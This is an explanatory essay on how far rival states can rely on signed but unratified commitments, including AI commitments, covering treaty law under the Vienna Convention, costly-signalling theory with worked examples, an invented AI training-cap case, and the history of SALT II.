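# How far rivals can rely on signed but unratified AI commitments

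## What signing, ratifying, reserving and withdrawing mean in law

Most treaties require a state first to sign, which endorses the text, and later to ratify, which is its consent to be bound. Years can pass between the two, and some states never ratify. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988, as the law professor Curtis Bradley noted in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty* (2002). A rival therefore has to decide what to expect of a state that has signed but not ratified. A promise is a credible commitment when the other side has good reason to expect its maker to keep it. Law supplies only some of those reasons, but it determines what a signatory has promised, which for most signatories is rather little.

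Governments and companies have both made promises about AI, but of those described here, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

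### From a text to an obligation

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which entered into force in 1980, sets out the rules on treaties. Its text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), covers treaties from drafting to end.

Adoption comes first and fixes the wording. All the states that drafted the text must consent to it, except at an international conference, where two thirds of those present and voting are enough. States then sign the treaty. Signing usually doesn't bind a state, but under Article 12 negotiators can agree that signature alone will, so a rival has to read a treaty's final clauses to know whether a signature is binding. Where ratification is necessary, the state normally deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps its records. For many large treaties, this is the UN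 Secretary-General. A state may attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of part of the treaty for itself, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

A treaty may not bind a state even after the state has ratified it. Each treaty sets its own conditions for entry into force, the moment at which it starts to bind the states that ratified it. Until then, a state that has ratified is a "contracting State" under the Vienna Convention, not a "party". The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, entered into force just under four years after its adoption in July 1998. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took twelve years, as Rydberg points out in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2024), and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in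 force.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. Most modern arms treaties let a party withdraw after a notice period, often of a few months. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one side can also entitle the other to suspend or end the treaty. A ratified treaty may therefore bind a party that wants to leave only until its notice period ends.

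### Who has to agree at home

In the United States the president negotiates and signs a treaty, but can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present consent. Even then, the president may decline to ratify. If all hundred senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. The United States signed the Vienna Convention, which includes rules on signatories' obligations, on April 24, 1970. Richard Nixon sent it to the Senate in November 1971 with a message included in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). More than half a century later, the Senate has not consented, and the United States remains only a signatory.

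China's constitution gives the decision on important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's yearly sessions. The country's president then ratifies the treaty based on the committee's decision. The Communist Party leads both the committee and the government, so the committee would be very unlikely to reject a treaty the leadership wanted. In Russia, ratification requires a federal law. A majority of the State Duma, the lower house, must pass it, the upper house must consider it, and the president must sign it. The Duma has at times used this power to delay treaties. It held up START II, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States signed in January 1993, until April 2000.

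These differences affect what a rival can infer from a missing ratification. An American president may badly want a treaty but lack the Senate votes for it. That explanation is much weaker for China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. A long delay in China more probably reflects the leadership's own preferences.

American presidents often avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress or on their own authority. US law distinguishes these agreements from treaties, but international law treats any written agreement between states that it governs as a treaty, "whatever its particular designation". The State Department explained to Nixon in 1971 that this covered even an exchange of notes. An executive agreement therefore binds the United States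 abroad as fully as a treaty does, but it lacks the evidence of support outside the president's party that a two-thirds vote would have given.

A political commitment, unlike a treaty, is a public promise, between states or by companies, that its makers do not intend to be legally binding. The same governments may use both forms on one subject. The Energy Charter of 1991 is a political declaration of principles on energy trade and supply, and the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 set legally binding rules on the same subject. Rydberg observes that Australia and Russia both later renounced the treaty but still appear on the list of signatories to the declaration. Staying on that list had no legal consequences for them. Companies cannot make treaties under the Vienna Convention, which covers only agreements between states. A rival therefore has no recourse under the law of treaties when a company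 drops a safety pledge or a government lets a summit declaration lapse.

### What a signatory already owes

A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has one legal duty, which lawyers call the interim obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose of a treaty". If the state signed subject to ratification, the duty lasts from signature "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force has the same duty, as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, had wanted the duty to begin earlier, once a state agreed to negotiate, but the final text does not include this, as Kritsiotis recounts in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose* (2018).

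Article 18 requires a signatory only to avoid acts that "would defeat" the treaty's object and purpose, not to obey the treaty's terms. Kritsiotis reads "would defeat" to mean that an act can breach this duty before it does its damage, if it would have that effect in time. The bar is still high, and Rydberg finds that no court or tribunal has ever held that a state violated Article 18. States seldom litigate such matters, so the record does not prove that no state has breached the rule, but a government considering a breach has no precedent of a penalty to deter it.

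The rule's hold on the United States is less certain than its hold on China or Russia, which have both joined the Vienna Convention. It could bind the United States only as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Rydberg treats it as customary, and the State Department told Nixon in 1971 that it was widely recognised in customary law. In 2002, Bradley thought the point unsettled and knew of no express American acceptance of the article. He also could not say how long the duty lasts when a signatory does nothing. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention forty years after signing it, which counts against reading a long silence as a clear intention not to join.

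A state can end this duty by declaring that it does not intend to join the treaty. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Rome Statute on December 31, 2000, three weeks before leaving office. Clinton spoke of "significant flaws" in the treaty and said he would not recommend sending it to the Senate until American concerns were met. On May 6, 2002, under George W. Bush, the under secretary of state John Bolton wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, in a letter the State Department released as *International Criminal Court* (2002). Bolton wrote that Washington would not be joining the court's treaty and that its earlier signature therefore left it with no legal duties, and he asked for the depositary's lists to show this. A UN spokesman said Annan would circulate the notice to all the states concerned, according to UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002).

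Critics objected to the policy, but Bradley judged the letter consistent with international law. A signatory has no obligation to ratify, and Article 18 itself provides for states that announce they will not. He saw two possible legal effects. If the United States later refused to help the court, nobody could say that the refusal defeated the purpose of a treaty it had signed. Other states would also find it harder to argue that the US signature had waived its objections to the trial of American citizens. Newspapers called the move "unsigning", but Kritsiotis points out that the signature remains and only the interim obligation ends.

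What the United States did next shows how little the duty had restrained it. It began persuading other governments to promise, in bilateral agreements, not to hand Americans over to the court. The law allowed this because the campaign started after the United States had sent its letter. The first such agreement, with Romania, dates from August 1, 2002, and an American official statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute puts the start of the campaign in the late summer of that year. These dates do not support Rydberg's view that the efforts put the United States in breach of Article 18 before it sent the letter.

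Article 18 sets no waiting period between a signatory's notice that it will not join a treaty and the end of its duty not to defeat the treaty's object. According to Rydberg, the duty ends on the day the notice reaches the depositary, not when the depositary passes it on, so a rival may learn of the notice only after the signatory is free. Sudan used the same form of letter for the Rome Statute in 2008, and the United States used it again for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. Russia dropped START II in 2002 through a public statement by its foreign ministry. Some publicity and formality seem necessary. At the Vienna conference, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way for a state to show it would not join was to frustrate the treaty's object. Critics answered that this would make the article pointless, because every breach would then be excused as a sign that the state did not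 intend to join.

### When an act defeats a treaty's purpose

The lawyers who drafted the rule had concrete examples in mind. Hersch Lauterpacht, who reported to the International Law Commission on treaties in 1953, imagined a state that promises to cede territory and, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property that should have gone with it. A Harvard research group had earlier described a state that signs a promise not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds the fort while ratification is pending. In both cases, one state spoils the particular thing that the two states had bargained over.

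Few modern treaties look like that. Klabbers (2001), in *How to defeat a treaty's object and purpose pending entry into force*, imagines a state that signs a disarmament convention, fully intends to ratify it, and meanwhile keeps buying the weapons the convention will ban. He concludes that this state does nothing unlawful on the regular reading of Article 18. The charge against it is even paradoxical, because its purchases show why the world needs the convention rather than defeating the convention's purpose. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, agree that the article seems to be written for bilateral bargains, but argue that confining it to them would go against the drafters' intent.

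Lawyers have proposed several tests to make the rule usable. Under one, a signatory breaks the rule if it acts in bad faith, meaning in order to cheat the others of what they had bargained for. The International Court of Justice used similar language in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, when it referred to acts "calculated to deprive" a treaty of its purpose, although that treaty was already in force. Bad faith is hard to prove because governments rarely reveal their motives to rivals. Klabbers instead proposes a test of manifest intent, under which it is enough that the conduct outwardly shows an intention to undermine the treaty, whatever officials privately had in mind.

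Motive is irrelevant if the question is whether the act makes the treaty pointless, either because nobody can perform it any longer or because performing it would be worth nothing. The state in Lauterpacht's example fails this standard, but very few others would. *The object and purpose of a treaty* (Jonas and Saunders, 2010) shows how much the standard could allow, arguing that one may reasonably believe the United States could carry out one nuclear test, or ten, without defeating the purpose of the test ban it has signed.

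Some lawyers read a signatory's obligations more strictly and would forbid it to break the treaty's essential clauses. Rydberg accepts that such a breach may be grave enough to defeat the whole treaty, but warns against equating a treaty's purpose with any one clause. Jonas and Saunders argue that the interval between signature and ratification gives legislatures time to examine a treaty. Legislatures cannot do this sensibly if the other side is changing the facts in the meantime, so a signatory should preserve the state of affairs that existed when it signed. This reading suits arms control best and would bind signatories most tightly, but no court has adopted it.

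### Applying a treaty before it is in force

States that want more than Article 18 offers can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Provisional application is binding, so a state that breaks a clause it is applying provisionally is responsible for the breach, whether or not the treaty as a whole has lost its purpose.

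Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2009 an arbitral tribunal held that the treaty had nonetheless bound Russia, and in 2014 the tribunal ordered it to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about 50 billion dollars. Russia had by then given notice that it would not join, and provisional application had ended on October 19, 2009, but claims about its earlier conduct could still proceed.

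Arms treaties have allowed provisional application of their central rules. A state signing the Arms Trade Treaty may declare that it will at once apply the articles on forbidden exports and on the assessment of other exports. The convention against landmines allows a similar declaration for its basic ban, but only by states that are ratifying. The limits on provisional application come mostly from domestic law. Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo, a UN rapporteur on the subject, has cautioned that governments should not use it to get round their own constitutions. Under Swiss law, provisional application ends if the government does not submit the treaty to parliament within six months. An American president could provisionally apply only what existing law and the president's own powers already permit.

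### An invented case: a cap on training

Suppose that two states, A and B, sign a treaty on large AI models. Neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations until both have agreed on safeguards, and the preamble gives the purpose as keeping models of that size out of uncontrolled use. Both must ratify. Before A does, a government laboratory in A completes a training run of three times the cap. (A private company's run would raise the further question of whether A answers for it, since Article 18 binds only states.)

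In a variant of this case, A starts no new run but already had a model of that size, which it trained before signing and kept under guard. Between signature and ratification, A publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model, and A cannot recall the copies.

| Test | A trains past the cap | A publishes the weights |
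|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | Breach only if A meant to cheat B, for instance by signing to slow B down | Breach only on the same proof; a sincere belief in open release would be a defence |
| Manifest intent (Klabbers) | Probably a breach if A ordered the run after signing; probably not if it was already under way | Probably a breach, since A knew the step was final |
| Loss of the treaty's point | No breach; the cap can still govern every later run | Breach, if guarding such models was what the treaty was for |
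| Essential clauses | Probably a breach; the cap is the central clause | Doubtful; the cap limits training and does not mention release |
| Status quo (Jonas) | Breach, unless A was already training at that scale | Breach |

The oversized run resembles Klabbers's example of a state that keeps buying weapons, and it is lawful on the usual reading of Article 18. B could argue that A can delete the model but not what its engineers learned from building it, so if a single run gave A a lasting lead, ratification would come too late to restore the balance B thought it was agreeing to. A tribunal might be receptive to that argument, but B would be unwise to rely on it. The published weights are closer to Lauterpacht's example of vanished property. Here B's case is strongest under the narrowest test, which is whether the treaty still has a point, though it would be weaker if the treaty's preamble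 were vaguer.

A's signature alone gives B no legal ground to expect that A will stay under the cap. It gives B some ground to expect that A will not do anything irreversible, but only while A remains a signatory. A could end that obligation by writing to the depositary that it does not intend to ratify, then publish the weights the next day.

If a clause applied the cap provisionally from the day of signature, the oversized run would breach the cap itself, and the five tests would not matter. A could still end provisional application by giving notice, but the treaty could delay the notice's effect, as the Energy Charter Treaty does for sixty days. A large training run can take longer than that, so B would want a longer delay and some way to see what A's laboratories were doing during it.

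## When a signature tells a rival something: cheap talk and costly signals

If state A signs a cap on AI training but does not ratify it, its rival, state B, can legally expect little from A. B may still learn something about A's plans from the signature. How much it learns depends on how much more likely a sincere government, which intends to comply, is to sign than an insincere government, which does not intend to comply. If both would sign just as readily, B learns nothing from the signature.

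### The condition a signal has to meet

Economists worked out the logic in the 1970s. In Michael Spence's model of 1973, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. A degree can then set them apart even if they learned nothing useful while getting it. For treaties, let b be what a government gains if its rival believes its promise. Let cₛ be what the signal costs a sincere government and cᵢ what it costs an insincere one, counting any penalty each expects to pay later. The signal separates the two when

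cₛ < b < cᵢ

Suppose B's restraint is worth 10 to A. If ratifying costs a sincere A 4 and an insincere A 15, only a sincere A will ratify. If signing costs them 1 and 2, both will sign, so the signature is close to cheap talk. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker the same, or nothing, whether or not the speaker means it. B also learns nothing from a costly act if the cost is the same for a sincere and an insincere A, since both will act at a cost of 8 and neither will at 12.

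The reward matters as much as the cost. If B's restraint were worth 20 to A, an insincere A would ratify too. A treaty that offers its signatories something valuable regardless of their conduct will therefore attract governments whose promises are less reliable. According to Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Bill Clinton's administration signed the Rome Statute to have a say in how the International Criminal Court developed. Signing gave the United States that say whether or not it meant to join.

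Arms control has a further difficulty, because an insincere government may gain more from its rival's trust than a sincere one. A sincere government gets its rival's restraint in return for its own, while an insincere one gets that restraint and a lead as well. The signal is therefore credible only if an insincere government would lose more by sending it than it would gain from both.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

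Most work on signals between states starts from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), which distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. Or they can sink costs, by spending money now on something such as moving troops, which they cannot get back whatever happens.

Tying hands separates sincere governments from insincere ones because only a government that breaks its promise suffers the penalty. A sunk cost falls on both. If it is the same for both, it separates them only when the sincere government has more to gain. That is plausible in a crisis over territory, where the state readiest to fight usually wants the land most, but much less plausible for a promise of restraint, where a government that plans to cheat may gain more. In that case, a sunk cost is informative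 only if a sincere government loses less by the sacrifice, as a state with no plans to build very large models would if it dismantled the equipment for training them.

Fearon expected the penalty for a broken commitment to come mostly from audience costs, the punishment a leader's own public inflicts for backing down. Michael Tomz tested this in 2007 with a survey experiment. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then did not. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that part of this disapproval was for making the threat at all. If so, a leader loses some approval even after following through, and the threat binds the leader less than the theory assumes.

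Historians and other critics doubt that the mechanism matters much outside surveys. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found it "hard to identify any case in which that mechanism played much of a role". Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. The experiments show that a public can punish an empty threat when a researcher describes it plainly, but not that leaders expect this or that rivals count on it.

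Audiences probably matter even less for treaties. Kelley and Pevehouse report in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that senators who opposed the International Criminal Court saw no electoral danger in it, even though polls put American support for the court as high as 70% in 2012. A State Department official told them that "Treaties don't have a constituency". A rival would therefore have little reason to expect American voters to punish a president for breaking a technical limit on AI training.

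### Costs paid later and costs that come back

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's pair was incomplete. Costs differ in whether the sender bears them now or later, and in whether they depend on what the sender does next. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it breaks its word. Two other combinations are possible.

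Instalment costs come later, whether or not the sender keeps its word. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the special storage at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total, and Quek estimates that maintaining the weapons at one base costs about $260 million a year. The expense and the risk of an accident continue for as long as the base does. But a rival has to guess whether the sender will keep paying, so it may discount the signal.

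The sender bears reducible costs up front but recovers some or all of them by doing what it said it would. When John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation made a war less costly to fight, though no easier to win, and so made the threat more believable. The same mechanism works for a promise in a treaty. A government that refits its laboratories to work within a cap recovers the money it spent only by staying within the cap.

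Quek tested all four types in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that country X had threatened war over territory and had incurred, or would incur, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
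| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no more convincing than none, except when the sender could recover it. For sunk and tied-hands costs, ratings rose only at the highest cost level. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between the costless and highest-cost versions (4.00 against 4.35) could easily be due to chance. Quek suggests that a small gesture may even show that the sender was unwilling to make a bigger one.

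The rows are hard to compare with one another. The costless versions should have received similar ratings, but these range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each scenario must have affected them. The respondents were also ordinary Americans who knew the exact cost and had no history with X. In an earlier game that Quek had participants play for money, senders with more resolve sank costs more often, as the theory predicts. Receivers who saw them do so were no more likely to give way, so a government can send a sound signal without convincing anyone.

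### What each step toward a treaty costs

Few real acts are purely one type of signal. Fearon recognised that troop movements, the standard example of a sunk cost, also tie hands. The steps in joining a treaty are similarly mixed, and they differ most in how much more they burden a government that intends to cheat than one that intends to comply.

| Step | Main type of cost | Extra cost to an insincere government |
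|---|---|---|
| Signature | Close to cheap talk; ties hands slightly | Very little, since it can end its interim obligation with a letter |
| Ratification | Sinks political effort; ties hands in law | It must later breach a binding treaty or withdraw openly |
| Implementing law | Sinks legislative time; ties hands at home | It must break or repeal its own law, perhaps in front of its own courts |
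| Inspection | Instalments, for as long as inspectors have access | High, if inspectors can find what it is hiding |
| Preparing to comply early | Reducible | It loses what it spent if it goes back to its old conduct |

Inspection is the most informative of these steps. Whether or not A is sincere, it bears the nuisance of visitors and some risk to its commercial and military secrets, but an insincere A also faces the likelihood that B will find the forbidden training run. Inspection also makes the other steps more informative, because a penalty for breaches does not constrain A if nobody will see them. These effects depend on good access. If inspectors may visit only the data centres that A chooses to list, accepting inspection is hardly riskier for an insincere A than for a sincere one.

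An implementing law can outlast the treaty behind it, as Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues for agreements that Congress approves by ordinary legislation. If a president withdraws from a treaty that has no implementing law, the treaty loses its direct effect inside the United States, whereas a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. A statute's value to B depends on what it requires. A law that orders companies to report large training runs would help B more than one that sets up an advisory committee.

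Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the four types to AI. They classed policy statements and votes in international bodies as tying hands, and spending on test facilities as a sunk cost. They classed continuing checks on the use of AI chips in data centres as an instalment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Counting policy statements as tying hands is generous, because a statement ties a government's hands only if someone will punish it for breaking its word, and governments usually phrase statements on AI loosely enough to avoid punishment.

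The report's best-known example is Anthropic, which gave up early revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until a competitor, OpenAI, had released a similar product. The report treated this as a more credible sign of caution than words would have been. Toner, one of its co-authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Even with the lost revenue, an outsider would find it hard to tell a company that waits out of caution from one whose product is not ready.

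### How far belief should move

B can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much A's signature should change its belief that A is sincere. Suppose B initially thinks A is 50% likely to be sincere, as if A were picked at random from 100 sincere governments and 100 insincere ones. If 95 of the sincere governments and 90 of the insincere ones sign the treaty, 95 of the 185 signatories are sincere, so A's signature should raise B's belief from 50% to about 51%. The figures here and in the table are invented for illustration.

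| What B sees | Sincere governments that do this | Insincere governments that do this | B's belief that A is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signs | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A refuses to sign | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| A ratifies | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A does not ratify | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| A does not ratify, and its legislature blocks many sincere leaders | 70% | 80% | 47% |

Each row starts again from 50%. Starting from the 51% B holds after a signature would change the ratification results by only about one point. How much B learns from a step depends on how much likelier sincere governments are to take it than insincere ones. They are four times as likely to ratify, but only 1.06 times as likely to sign. Because nearly everyone signs, B learns more from a refusal than from a signature.

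The effect also depends on how much B already trusts A. If B initially thought A was 20% likely to be sincere, ratification would raise that estimate to 50%, while a signature would raise it only to 21%. Rivals usually begin with low trust, so even an informative signal may leave them undecided.

In practice, signatures seem to depend on things other than an intention to comply. In the three months after September 11, 2001, the number of signatories to a convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many were slow to ratify. Elsig and Milewicz think diplomats partly explain such gaps between signing and ratification. Diplomats who have spent months drafting a text and trading concessions with foreign colleagues want their governments to sign it, but they have much less influence on the parliaments that ratify.

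To test this, they looked at 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. Each additional diplomat at a state's mission to the United Nations made signature between 0.8% and 1.9% more likely, but had no clear effect on ratification. They could also count the delegates at the negotiations for thirteen prominent treaties. Each extra delegate made signature 1.5% to 5.3% more likely, but the effect on ratification disappeared once they allowed for other differences between states. States that care more about a treaty may send more people, which would explain some of the link with signature but would not easily explain why the same states were no more likely to ratify.

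Signatures can also indicate that a problem is serious. Hugh-Jones (2016) studied 126 environmental agreements and found that ratification was more likely when the signatories included countries with extensive expertise. Legislators elsewhere apparently took those signatures as evidence of the problem's seriousness. If the leading AI powers sign a treaty on some danger, other governments may reasonably conclude that those powers' experts believe the danger is real. Those governments would still have little evidence that the signatories will restrain themselves.

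### When the legislature is the obstacle

The last row of the table applies to countries where a leader may want a treaty but fail to get it through the legislature. If 70% of sincere governments also fail to ratify, a missing ratification lowers B's belief only from 50% to 47%. This assumes that the legislature obstructs only sincere leaders, so insincere governments fail to ratify at the same rate as before. If it blocked the same share of treaties from both, 92.5% of insincere governments would fail to ratify, and B's belief would fall to 43%. Either way, B learns far less than it would from a state like China, where the leadership can ratify more or less when it likes.

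Kelley and Pevehouse collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate took another two years on average, but one treaty waited 41. About a quarter never completed the process. That is a better record than the Senate's reputation implies, but it counts only treaties that a president was willing to sign. *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, a book on the country's wider record, describes staying out of treaties as the norm and attributes this to the number of people who can stop one.

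Outright opposition explains only some of the failures, and Kelley and Pevehouse argue that the obstacle is often time. Senate floor time is scarce, a handful of opponents can use up much of it, and leaders would rather use it for domestic bills that voters notice. In 1995, when Clinton wanted to submit the Convention on the Rights of the Child, Jesse Helms and 26 other senators introduced a resolution urging him not to. Twenty-seven senators were too few to defeat a treaty, but a president could foresee a long fight.

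If this account is right, treaties should do worse when presidents are strong, because a strong president has better uses for the Senate's time. The data support this prediction. When the president's party held 50% of the seats in Congress rather than 35%, the median treaty took nearly three years longer to reach the Senate. Treaties that needed an implementing law took about 40% longer to win consent. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when domestic lawmaking slows down, compared with 4.2 in years without a national election. Ideology also mattered, since treaties moved more slowly under conservative chairs of the Foreign Relations Committee.

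B should not excuse every delay on these grounds. Senate consent can come quickly, as it did in 2003, when the United States signed the protocols admitting new members to NATO in March and the Senate consented by May. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging George W. Bush to submit a tobacco control treaty, but he did not submit it himself in his first six years as president. He was probably sincere but had other priorities. A missing ratification is therefore still evidence that the leader did not think the treaty worth a political fight, and such a leader may not give up much to comply with it.

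B also needs a separate estimate for the leader's successors. Suppose B is 90% sure that A's president will keep to the unratified cap, but gives the other party a 50% chance of winning the next election. If that party would keep to the cap 30% of the time, B's confidence for the years after the election is 60%. If ratification would raise that 30% to 70%, B's confidence would be 80%. These numbers are also invented. A failed ratification can matter a great deal to B even when B learns almost nothing from it about the president's own intentions, because ratification was the step most likely to bind a successor.

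Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, asked why American presidents ever seek a two-thirds Senate vote when they could make an executive agreement. Martin argued that when a president accepts this long and uncertain process, other governments infer that the United States intends to comply. If so, presidents should use treaties for the agreements with the most at stake. Martin tested this prediction on a large collection of American agreements from 1980 to 1999.

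One objection is that presidents may not be choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement. The law professor Oona Hathaway found no "identifiable, rational basis" for which agreements become treaties, and attributes the pattern to habits that developed around particular subjects. Kelley and Pevehouse add that officials usually settle the form when negotiations begin. If custom makes arms agreements treaties and trade deals executive agreements, B can infer little from the form alone. Getting a treaty through the Senate is still hard, however. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* reports that the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Obama's presidency. It also found that treaties last longer on average than agreements approved by ordinary majorities in Congress.

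### Do treaties change conduct or only sort states?

States that ratify treaties mostly comply with them. This may be because a treaty constrains its members, making them behave better than they otherwise would, or because it screens them, with mainly states that would have complied anyway choosing to join. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars have tended to treat commitment and signalling as alternatives. Whether a treaty constrains or screens matters to B if A's interests might change after A joins.

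The closest study of this question is the political scientist Beth Simmons's 2000 work on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Researchers call this "signing", but acceptance binds the state at once, so it is closer to ratification. Simmons found that members that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

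von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted the obligation. Most of the improvement thus came before the promise. IMF staff generally encouraged a country to accept only after it had removed its restrictions, so the states that joined were the ones that had already shown they could comply.

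Von Stein then used a statistical model designed to account for causes nobody can measure, such as political will. In this model, the obligation made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens out states that do not mean to comply, because joining takes enough effort in advance to deter them. Joining is therefore a credible signal to markets, even if the legal obligation adds little.

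Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects to suffer for a breach will join only if it thinks it can comply, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Even improvement before joining could be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to keep a promise they took seriously.

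They also found faults in von Stein's statistics. One variable predicted almost perfectly which states had signed, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they ran the same model without its correction for hidden causes, the effect in the year after a state's last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction. Most of the gap between von Stein's result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, such as how each had allowed for the passage of time.

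Simmons and Hopkins instead compared similar countries directly. They paired between 42 and 47 countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not. The paired countries had restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and other respects. In the year after acceptance, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Pairing also cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries, which was von Stein's original concern. Their criticism of von Stein's model is convincing, but their own evidence that acceptance constrains countries is less secure than it looks from the 24-point estimate alone.

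B could trust a new member of Article VIII in the short run on either account, but the two accounts have different implications once circumstances change. Suppose A ratifies the training cap while its laboratories are behind, and two years later they are ahead. If treaties only screen, A's ratification was evidence about a situation that no longer exists, and B should reconsider whether to trust A. If they also constrain, A should still show some restraint, though perhaps not if breaking the cap offered a large military advantage. The penalty that Simmons and Hopkins have in mind would also be weaker for AI, because currency restrictions are fairly visible and a secret training run might not be.

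Article VIII screens countries well because IMF staff review their conduct before they join. A signature normally involves no such check, but a rival can sometimes create one by delaying its own ratification. *Before Ratification* (2018) reports that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing trade agreements with richer states but before ratification. It suggests they did so to win over influential groups in the partner country, whose ratification they still needed. B could similarly wait to ratify until A has passed its implementing law or opened its largest data centres to a first inspection. A would then take on part of the burden of complying before it gained anything from B.

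## SALT II and other arms limits kept without a treaty in force

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, yet both stayed within most of its limits until late 1986. A rival judging by the signature alone would not have predicted this. Signing had required little of either country, and Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, had campaigned against the treaty. The two countries also kept roughly to a limit on underground nuclear tests for most of the sixteen years between signing and ratifying it. New START, which the United States and Russia did ratify, expired in February 2026, but Russia promised to respect its limits anyway.

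### What SALT II limited

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 hoping for a quick agreement that would lead to deep cuts, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). The treaty he and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979, was more modest. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles, and no more than 1,200 could be multiple-warhead missiles. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile.

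SALT II had no inspections. Each side would check the other with its own satellites and other equipment, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* explains. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. The negotiators therefore agreed that once a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Each side could then check the limits without the other's help, which mattered a good deal once the treaty had no legal force.

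Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only nine to six that November, so it was already in some trouble when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never took the treaty up again.

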